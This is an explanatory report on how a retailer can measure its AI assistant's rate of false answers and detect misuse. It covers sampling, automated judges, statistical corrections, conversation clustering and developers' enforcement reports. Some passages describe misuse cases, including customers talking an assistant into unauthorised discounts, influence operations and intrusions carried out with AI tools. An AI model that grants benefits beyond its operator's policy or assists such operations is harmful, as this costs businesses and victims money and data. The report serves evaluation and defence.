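The retailer could count false claims, answers that contain a false claim, or conversations that contain one. The choice greatly changes the rate. Suppose each answer makes five factual claims, each conversation has three answers, and every claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. Then 4.9% of answers and 14% of conversations contain a false claim. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) found hallucinations in 31.4% of 800 answers from real 2023 chats, and in 40.8% of the 400 conversations those answers came from.

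A new model can reduce the error rate per claim while barely changing the share of answers that contain an error. In April 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. The retailer's customers act on whole answers, so the share of answers with an error is the sensible main measure. If answers grow longer, tracking the error rate per claim as well will help explain changes in that share.

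An estimate also needs a rule for how severe an error must be to count. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts both minor and major errors in its claim rate but only major errors in its response rate. Its accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 4.5% of the claims by the model gpt-5-thinking were wrong, 4.8% of its responses had a major error, and its average response made 7.2 correct claims. That is about 34 wrong claims per 100 responses, but only about 5 of those responses had a major error. Either most of the wrong claims must have been minor, or a few responses must have contained many of them. The share of responses with any error could be several times 4.8%.

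Finally, the retailer has to decide how to count questions the assistant declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 75% of them wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. Excluding declined questions narrows the gap, since 76% of o4-mini's attempts and 54% of gpt-5-thinking-mini's attempts were wrong. The retailer should publish the share of declined questions next to the error rate, because an assistant that sent every question to a human would never confabulate but would also be useless.

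### Drawing and checking the sample

In a simple random sample, every answer the assistant gave that month has the same chance of selection. The retailer can number the answers in its log and let software draw 500. The log has to be complete, because if the retailer keeps only conversations that ended in a complaint, the sample will represent only those conversations. Reviewers shouldn't see whether the customer pressed thumbs-down, since that could sway their verdict.

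Reviewers then check each answer against the help page and the order record from the time of the reply, and check that the page was right. Some answers will be impossible to verify. If reviewers find 10 false answers among the 500 and cannot verify another 50, the share of false answers in the sample is between 2% and 12%. Replacing those 50 with answers that are easier to verify would hide this uncertainty, and unverifiable answers may well be false more often than the rest.

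Two people should review some of the same answers independently. Their raw agreement can look excellent when errors are rare. Say that two reviewers each flag 20 of 1,000 answers but have only 5 in common. They agree on 970 answers, or 97%, although they disagree about most of the answers that either of them flagged. Statisticians therefore use kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

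kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each flagged 2% of answers at random would agree 96.08% of the time, so kappa here is only about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ren and colleagues had three annotators label the same 200 conversations and obtained a kappa of 0.591, which they call moderate. A single annotator labelled the other 200.

One of their examples shows why reviewers need written rules. A user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model replied with a description of the drug. The annotators counted this as a hallucination because the reply did not match the request. Another team might have considered it a tactful refusal and left it out of the count.

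### How precise the result is

If 10 of the 500 sampled answers are false, the best estimate is 2%, but another 500 answers would have given a slightly different number. A standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) runs from 1.1% to 3.6%, or 11,000 to 36,000 false answers a month. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many answers. With 40 false answers in a sample of 2,000, for example, it would run from 1.5% to 2.7%.

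A sample with no errors also needs an interval. As with the clean launch test, after n correct answers the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence (the rule of three). No errors in 300 answers is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1%, which for the retailer would mean 10,000 false answers a month.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that these intervals are valid only if the retailer fixes the sample size beforehand. A manager who checks the tally every day and stops when it seems low enough will report rates that are too low. The intervals also assume that the answers are independent. If reviewers pick whole conversations and check every answer in them, one wrong help page may cause three wrong answers, so the analyst should treat the conversation as the sampled item when calculating the interval.

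### Automated judges

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each answer needs about 42 hours to check 500. An automated judge, meaning a model that labels another model's outputs, can check the whole month's answers. For one set of tests in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had its o3 model list the factual claims in a response. Other copies of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten, using web search, and marked each one true, false or unsure. The retailer's judge would use help pages and order records instead of the web, and flag any answer with a false claim.

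Many of the flags will be wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 machine-flagged instances in answers about European heart guidelines. The answers came from a test, not a deployment. Only 284 instances (47%) were true hallucinations, while 235 (39%) were mistakes by the automated verifier and the remaining 87 were deviations between sources or mismatched versions. Items flagged in all four arms of the experiment were true hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged in only one.

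Of the 59 distinct items that experts confirmed as hallucinations, 42% had a wrong numeric threshold and 10% had an invented attribution. A wrong number of days for returning a kettle is also a threshold error, and is easy to overlook in an otherwise accurate answer.

An audit of flagged answers can't reveal what the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that screened agents handling multi-turn customer transactions in live use, and found that it caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate, and that nobody can set an upper bound on the true rate without independent human labels. The retailer should be suspicious of a dashboard that shows no confabulations for months.

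When OpenAI validated the automated grader that produced the GPT-5 figures for ChatGPT traffic, humans agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans did. This is plausible because the grader could search the web and people get tired. But the agreement rate doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed errors, and the 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the estimated error rate of 4.5%.

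Removing personal data can also cause a judge to flag accurate replies as confabulated. OpenAI's tests on representative ChatGPT prompts suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI suspected that its process for removing identifying details had caused some false positives. The retailer could have the same problem if it deletes order numbers from the customer's messages but leaves them in the replies, because the judge might then mistake a real order number for a fabricated one.

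### Semantic entropy

A judge needs a source to check against. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed for arbitrary errors, needs none, because it measures whether the model keeps changing its answer. For the kettle question, it would work like this:

1. The retailer puts the same question to the model ten times, with the same system prompt and retrieved documents, and with the usual randomness switched on.
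2. A language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other, so "you have 30 days" and "returns close after 30 days" go together.
3. Software measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

If all ten answers mean 30 days, there is one group and the entropy is 0. If six mean 30 days, three mean 60 and one means 14, the entropy is about 0.90. Ten answers with different meanings would give the maximum of about 2.30. The retailer flags answers whose entropy is above a threshold set using questions with known answers. Comparing meanings matters because a model can word one correct fact in ten ways, and comparing only the wording would make the model look uncertain.

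For longer answers, software first splits the answer into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. It then repeats the three steps for every question.

The method misses consistent errors. If the help page still gives the old deadline, all ten answers will give 60 days and the entropy will be 0. It also produces false alarms, since a request to recommend a kettle may get ten different good replies. The share of answers with high entropy is therefore not a confabulation rate. Entropy is more useful for deciding which answers a person should read first.

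### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If the retailer knows how often its judge errs, it can work back from the share of flagged answers to the share of false ones. It needs the judge's sensitivity (Se), the share of false answers that the judge flags, and its specificity (Sp), the share of correct answers that it leaves unflagged. Let p be the true confabulation rate and q the share of all answers that the judge flags. Flags come from false answers that the judge caught and from correct answers that it flagged by mistake:

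q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and therefore

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, which goes back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Suppose the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 6.5% of answers. Then p = (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%.

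Counting answers gives the same result. Of 1,000,000 answers, 20,000 are false, and the judge flags 16,000 of them. It also flags 5% of the 980,000 correct answers, which is 49,000. That makes 65,000 flags, about three quarters of them on correct answers. A retailer that published the raw flag rate of 6.5% would overstate the rate of false answers more than threefold.

The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity is 0.94 instead of 0.95, the same 6.5% of flags gives a rate of about 0.7%, and if it is 0.96, about 3.3%. At 0.93 the formula gives a negative rate, a sign that the specificity is wrong or has changed. Because most answers are correct, a single percentage point of specificity accounts for 9,800 flags, about half the number of false answers. Sensitivity matters much less. Changing it from 0.80 to 0.70 or 0.90 moves the estimate only to 2.3% or 1.8%.

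In practice the retailer has to estimate both numbers from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a way to divide up the labelling that narrows the interval. Even so, estimating a specificity of about 0.95 to within one percentage point requires about 1,800 correct answers. If reviewers find those answers by sampling the month's log at random, they can count the false ones they come across. That count gives the confabulation rate directly, to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is more precise than the corrected estimate.

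The correction is more useful when the retailer can reuse an old calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reuse is possible in principle even after the model changes, provided the judge is equally accurate on the new model's answers. That is a strong condition, because a more fluent model may make errors that are harder to spot. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is close to zero, because the formula divides by it.

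*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) adds that the calibration set must represent the answers under study. A set of questions about orders would reveal little about how the judge handles return deadlines. The paper also includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity in the final result. A judge that caught all 15 false answers in a small calibration set may still have a sensitivity below 100%.

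*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a different problem, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers applied these values to 65,704 pairs and calculated intervals by resampling both the papers and the two accuracy figures 10,000 times. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%, a range that would be too wide for the formula to be useful for a confabulation rate near 2%.

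### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference is a way of using a judge without having to know its sensitivity and specificity. People label a small random sample, and the judge labels both that sample and everything else. In the form given in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the estimate is

rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

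where λ is a weight that the analyst chooses. Suppose reviewers find 21 false answers in a random sample of 1,000, or 2.1%. The judge flags 6.9% of those same answers but only 6.5% of the rest of the month's. The sample probably contained slightly more dubious answers than usual, so the estimate should come down a little. With λ at 0.24, it becomes 2.1% − 0.24 × 0.4% = 2.0%.

The judge's false alarms do not bias the estimate, because they raise both of its rates equally and cancel in the subtraction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) states the general result that, for any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, and that with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

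When false answers are rare, the retailer gains most from a judge that seldom flags correct ones. If 2% of answers are false, and the judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, the best λ is about 0.24. The judge and 1,000 human labels then give an estimate as precise as about 1,220 human labels would alone. Setting λ to 1 would add so much noise from the judge that the estimate would be less precise than one from the 1,000 labels alone. With a judge that caught 90% of false answers and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of correct ones, the same 1,000 labels would give the precision of more than 3,300.

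*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs. When the judge's labels carry no information, these formulas reduce to the usual ones for a sample labeled only by humans. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* warns that the usual intervals become unreliable in small samples and suggests bootstrap methods, which resample the data many times. Having only 21 false answers in a sample is a reason to use these methods.

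The human labels must come from the same population as the machine labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* reports a separate audit of 288 items but does not use it to correct the machine labels, because nothing showed that its results would carry over. Likewise, the retailer can't use last spring's labels to correct this month's flags without assuming that the judge's accuracy hasn't changed.

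### Searching where errors are likely

If 2% of answers are confabulations, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20, so reviewers spend nearly all their time on correct answers. To find and fix failures, they should look where failures are likely. NIST suggests active learning, which serves this purpose. Stratified sampling is a simpler alternative, in which the retailer divides the answers into groups and draws a random sample from each.

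The retailer could form two groups from the judge's flags and review 500 answers from each:

| Group | Answers in the month | Reviewed | False answers found | Answers that each reviewed one represents | Estimated false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 65,000 | 500 | 123 | 130 | 15,990 |
| Unflagged | 935,000 | 500 | 2 | 1,870 | 3,740 |

*All figures are invented.*

The reviewers find 125 false answers, about six times as many as a simple random sample would have produced. The raw share of 12.5% (125 out of 1,000) far overstates the confabulation rate because the retailer deliberately oversampled flagged answers. To estimate the rate, the retailer has to weight each reviewed answer by the number of answers it represents. This gives a total of 19,730 false answers, or 2.0% of the month's answers. In this example, the margin of error is also about a third smaller than for a simple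 random sample of the same size.

Weighting works only if every answer had some chance of selection, and the retailer has to record that chance when it draws the sample. If reviewers read only flagged answers, weighting cannot account for the false answers that the judge missed, which here would be about 4,000 a month. Active learning complicates the calculation because earlier labels influence which answers reviewers read next. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that combines judges with human labels assumes a fixed sampling plan, though newer methods allow for adaptive selection. The simplest safeguard is to keep a small random sample separate from the active search and calculate the rate from that sample alone.

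*K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a Korean field test of a deployed financial assistant that looks up documents before it replies. Human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 for errors of any kind, including outdated documents and answers that needed trimming. Financial experts inspected 434 of the flagged answers in detail and confirmed 224, or 51.6%, as hallucinations. The researchers applied that share to all 960 and estimated that 21.9% of all answers contained a hallucination. This estimate assumes that the 526 flagged answers not inspected in detail contained hallucinations at the same rate.

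That estimate is right only if the 434 flagged answers the experts inspected were typical of all 960, and if the 1,305 unflagged answers contained no hallucinations. The 224 confirmed hallucinations make up 9.9% of all answers. If every flagged answer the experts did not inspect were also a hallucination, the figure would be 33.1%. Rechecking a few hundred unflagged answers would have shown whether the assessors had missed any hallucinations.

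### Rates measured in real use

Published rates for real or realistic use differ by a factor of six or more, largely because they count different things:

| System | Answers examined | Who labelled them | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots of 2023 (Ren and colleagues) | 800 answers from public chats | Three annotators for half, one for the rest | Answers with any hallucination, including replies that miss the request | 31.4% |
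| Korean financial assistant (*K-FinHallu*) | 2,265 answers in an internal field test | Human assessors, then financial experts for 434 answers | Answers with a hallucination, extrapolated | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025) | Responses to prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic | Automated grader with web access | Responses with a major factual error | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI, 2025) | As for GPT-4o | As for GPT-4o | As for GPT-4o | 4.8% |

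The two OpenAI rows can be compared with each other because they used the same prompts, grader and definition. The table does not show that gpt-5-thinking is more reliable than the Korean assistant, because the two systems were tested differently. The Korean assistant answered questions about finance, and experts decided what counted as confabulation. OpenAI's model answered the full range of questions ChatGPT users ask, and an automated grader looked only for major errors.

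The figure from Ren and colleagues is out of date because it comes from chats with old models, held between April and August 2023. The 800 answers were also not a random sample of those chats. The researchers kept only English conversations with exactly two questions, discarded unsafe ones, and left out groups of conversations that were mainly requests for stories or code. They then sorted the rest by topic and took the conversations closest to the centre of each topic. The rate varied widely by subject, reaching 60% for problems with mathematics and numbers.

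Even for a single model, the rate depends heavily on the test. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 40%, because the benchmark consists of hard factual questions and the model had to rely on memory. OpenAI's first test on prompts like those in ChatGPT conversations put the model's error rate at 4.5% of claims, and 4.8% of its responses had a major error. In a later test on prompts designed to mirror such conversations, the figures for the same model were 1.1% and 7.3%, according to Aigazine's report on the GPT-5.2 system card. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.8% and 5.8% in that later test, better than gpt-5-thinking on both measures. Comparing its 5.8% with the older model's original 4.8% would wrongly suggest that the newer model was worse.

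OpenAI's system cards for 2026 rely more on conversations in which users had flagged an error. These conversations are good for checking whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but they cannot show how often it errs in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that readers should not interpret the results as production rates. The blogger thezvi also points out in *GPT 5.5* that building a test this way, from an older model's failures, should in theory give any new model a small edge.

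In July 2026 OpenAI came closer to a production rate by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol. It described the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low, but added that the judge for this category was known to have lower precision, so more of its flags were wrong. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared them with the original results, the rates for different kinds of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI also identifies such behaviour by judging the model's written reasoning. An honest mistake may not show up there, so this rate probably covers fewer errors than one based on checking answers against sources.

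A percentage alone can give a buyer little information, as the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows. OpenAI lists a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement for *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) and found that Astra's figure had dropped to 2% and returned to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI told her that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run.

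Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not even give the number of test items, without which nobody outside OpenAI can calculate an interval. A result of 4.2% on 500 items would be compatible with a true rate of 2.8% to 6.3%, while on 5,000 items the range would be 3.7% to 4.8%. Before relying on such a figure, the retailer should ask the developer how many items the test had, how it chose them, who or what graded them, and what counted as an error. Even with full answers, the retailer would still need a sample from its own log, because no developer's test contains the retailer's help pages or its customers' questions.

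## Finding misuse in usage records

Random sampling lets the retailer estimate how often its assistant confabulates, but it is a slow way to find the few people who misuse the assistant. They rarely report themselves, so the retailer has to infer misuse (use for harmful purposes or against its usage policy) from what people type, what the assistant replies and what each account does over time.

A single conversation seldom reveals what the user intended. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Anthropic's assistant Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. A marketing department might ask for the same thing, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's usage policy. When investigators looked at the accounts together, they found a coordinated operation and removed it. A reviewer who sees only one conversation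 can just as easily mistake a harmless request for misuse, as when a novelist asks about household poisons.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most monitoring starts with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible fraud" and "no concern". The retailer should run them on both customers' messages and the assistant's replies, because a polite question about discounts matters only if the assistant grants 40% off. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several classifiers at once during a conversation, each a version of Claude used to detect one kind of harm. It also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, using hashes (short codes computed from a file). Unlike a classifier, which sorts text that nobody has reviewed, hash matching identifies files that somebody has already examined.

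An account's history adds context. Forty similar requests in an hour, or the same text from a dozen new accounts, would warrant review even if every message were harmless. A person then reads the flagged conversation alongside the order record and classifies it as misuse, a harmless breach of the rules, or unclear.

Some cases never trigger a classifier, and the retailer hears of them from outsiders. A victim may forward a message that a fraudster wrote with the assistant, a security researcher may report a weakness, or the developer may warn the retailer about suspicious traffic. Developers also combine their own monitoring with outside sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a scam network in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence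 partners and public sources.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose misuse is rarer than in the earlier example and occurs in only 100 of the month's 1,000,000 exchanges. The retailer's classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other exchanges.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
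| No misuse | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

*All figures are invented and rounded.*

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, about 8%, are correct. Innocent exchanges outnumber misuse by about 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more false flags than there are cases of misuse. If 1,000 exchanges involved misuse instead of 100, 47% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of misuse and innocent exchanges, 99.9% of its flags would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.9% figure, so the retailer should ask how common misuse was in the vendor's test.

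At five minutes each, reading 1,090 flagged exchanges takes about 91 hours a month. Reviewers would see about 11 harmless exchanges for each real case, and after many false alarms they may start to dismiss flags without reading closely. The retailer could make the classifier stricter. If that raised specificity to 99.99% but halved sensitivity to 45%, reviewers would have only 145 flags to read, and 31% of them would be real cases, but the classifier would miss 55 of the 100 cases. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm, since a missed request for a poem costs the retailer almost nothing but a missed fraud can cost a customer their savings.

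If every flag came from a different account, automatic bans would shut out about 1,000 innocent customers along with 90 misusers, and appeals might correct few of the mistakes. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, receiving 52,000 appeals and overturning 1,700 bans. If the retailer's innocent customers appealed at the same rate, it would hear from about 36 of the 1,000. Innocent people may well appeal more often than spammers do, but many would shop elsewhere instead. A low number of overturned bans is therefore weak evidence that the other bans were right. The retailer would do better to have a person read the conversation before any ban, to tell the customer which rule they broke, and to give any appeal to a different reviewer.

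Counting flags per account can remove many false alarms. Suppose the 1,000,000 exchanges come from about 500,000 customers with two each, apart from five misusers with 20 each. If the classifier's errors were independent, the chance of wrongly flagging both of an innocent customer's exchanges would be one in a million. The retailer could expect to see an innocent customer with two flags about once every two months, while each misuser would have about 18 flags every month.

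Real errors are not independent. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged whole categories of conversation, including advice on CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Someone who often discusses one of these topics will set off the classifier repeatedly. At the retailer, a pest controller who asks about poisons every week might do the same. Repeated flags are a good reason to read an account's conversations first, but they don't prove misuse. The rule will also miss someone who tries a trick once and succeeds.

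The ten missed exchanges are hard to find because they are scattered among 998,910 unflagged ones, about one in every 100,000. A random sample small enough to review would contain too few of them to measure the classifier's sensitivity. The retailer can test the classifier on known examples of misuse, but this measures its sensitivity only to the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to include. Tips about missed cases can reveal other kinds, so the retailer should add each reported case to its tests.

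### Summarising conversations by the million

A classifier looks for harms that its makers have defined. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") to find patterns that nobody had defined in advance, without having staff read raw conversations. In ordinary research use, it works as follows:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software adds simple counts, such as the number of messages.
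2. Another program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups, or clusters, around central points.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short summary.
4. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
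5. Clio arranges the remaining clusters from broad to narrow, so that an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the right broad category for 94%, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private data in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so cost need not prevent a retailer from building something similar.

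The 94% figure is for topics, which are much easier to recognise than motives. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the company's accuracy figures in support of clusters based on judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions, because the original tests did not cover such judgements. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot definitively establish intent, and that finding no suspicious clusters doesn't prove there was no misuse. Clio is also unsuitable for finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not automatically ban accounts based on clusters alone.

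Clio helped Anthropic find coordinated abuse. Besides the keyword operation, it grouped many accounts that used the same complex instructions for sexually explicit role-play, and it helped identify accounts that were reselling access to Claude. The team also used it to check the company's classifiers. A model gave each conversation a "concern score" from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average score in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The team found likely errors where the two measures diverged. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated the concern score as the truth, so the comparison could not reveal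 misuse that both the model and the classifiers missed.

Anthropic renamed its Clio system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on the *Clio* (2024) announcement. In a pilot that year, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations, seeing only the aggregated results. Anthropic passes aggregated data about apparent misuse from such studies to its safeguards team. It acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic removed every answer to one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

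In its guidance for the pilot, Anthropic says the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions to the model favour clear descriptions of harm. For example, ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". A model that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so if the retailer's "discount manipulation" cluster grew by half between October and November, the change might come from the clustering. Anthropic therefore recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to learn what each category contains.

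### What developers' misuse reports count

Developers mainly publish two kinds of evidence about misuse, case studies and enforcement totals. OpenAI's case studies usually describe operations or clusters of accounts. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 8, 2026) describes two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) covers one cluster of accounts, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) covers two. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). A network may have three accounts or three thousand, so the number of networks is a poor measure of the volume of misuse.

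Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". A retailer can learn from them what skilled attackers attempt, but it would be wrong to assume that its own misusers resemble these attackers. Anthropic also says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Readers cannot tell from that alone how much is due to stronger safeguards, fewer users or misuse that the company failed to detect.

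Even a large set of cases can be unrepresentative. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. The 832 were "just a subset" of the accounts banned in that period, and Anthropic chose those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Attackers who got further probably left more detail behind, which could make late-stage activity look more common than it was.

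Enforcement totals cover far more accounts but are hard to interpret. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000, a fall of 37%, before the total more than doubled to 1.45 million in the second half. These changes could reflect changes in misuse, the number of users, the quality of detection, or a few operators opening accounts automatically. Anthropic also described its enforcement in terms of usage policy violations in 2025, but its 2026 page adds its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Some of the latest bans may therefore concern people who did nothing harmful but used Claude from an unsupported country.

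None of these totals comes with the number of accounts that Anthropic had or checked. 1.45 million bans would be 1.45% of 100 million accounts but 14.5% of 10 million. Dividing by the right number of accounts would still give a rate of bans, not of misuse, because it would include people banned by mistake and leave out misusers who weren't caught. One person can also lose several accounts. To compare two periods, a reader would need the number of active accounts, the number of conversations screened, the reasons for the bans and an estimate of how many were mistaken.

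### Attempted, blocked and successful misuse

A ban is weak evidence of what the person achieved. In the Russian operation that OpenAI reported in October, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. The operators described successes in their reports, but people who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate. The Russian campaign that OpenAI described in August appears to have reached relatively small audiences. Intruders in some of Anthropic's cases achieved much more. In one, they used Claude and gained access to an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. A developer can therefore describe an operation as "disrupted"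 even if it had already done serious damage.

The retailer should record three things about each case: what the person attempted, how the assistant responded, and what happened afterwards. Suppose that in the month with 100 misusing exchanges, the assistant refused 70 requests and went along with 30, and that six customers obtained money as a result. The next month brings 200 attempts, but after a change to the system prompt the assistant refuses 190 and only two customers obtain money. A chart of attempts would show misuse doubling, while losses fell by two thirds. (These figures too are invented.)

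The conversation shows the attempt and the reply, but the retailer has to check its refund and payment records to see whether anyone lost money. Classifier flags are a poor substitute for either the conversation or the records. Tamkin and colleagues point out that misuse a classifier misses may still fail, because the model can refuse. A flagged request may also have succeeded before anyone read the flag.

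### What the deployer and the developer each see

The retailer can identify its customers and employees, so it can check whether a person who talked the assistant into a discount also claimed three refunds last week, or whether an employee who asked for a client's address was working on that client's order. It also knows its own policy, so it can recognise breaches that a developer would consider harmless, such as a request for homework help. The developer seldom knows who is typing, but it can compare traffic from many companies and may recognise a particular misuse campaign from investigations elsewhere.

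Even a developer sees only part of a misuse campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that the people behind it may use different AI models at different stages. Contracts can further limit what a developer sees. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic ran Clio for safety investigations on only a subset of the traffic from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. It excluded some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data. A retailer that negotiates such a contract to protect its customers' privacy should assume that the developer will detect less misuse on its behalf.

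Stolen access is a form of misuse that the developer and the retailer may each fail to recognise alone. An API key is a secret code that identifies a paying customer to the developer. In its September report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole a victim's API keys from the victim's software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To a developer, such requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. They would not appear in the retailer's conversation log, because they never pass through its assistant. The retailer could discover the theft by comparing the number of requests on the developer's bill with the number in its own log, preferably every day.

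### The Binance theft

Companies also need to monitor the AI tools they give their own staff. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. The intrusion began in June, and the attackers compromised one engineer's computer through a fake recruitment process. On October 20 they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems that two other developers used. On October 29 they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

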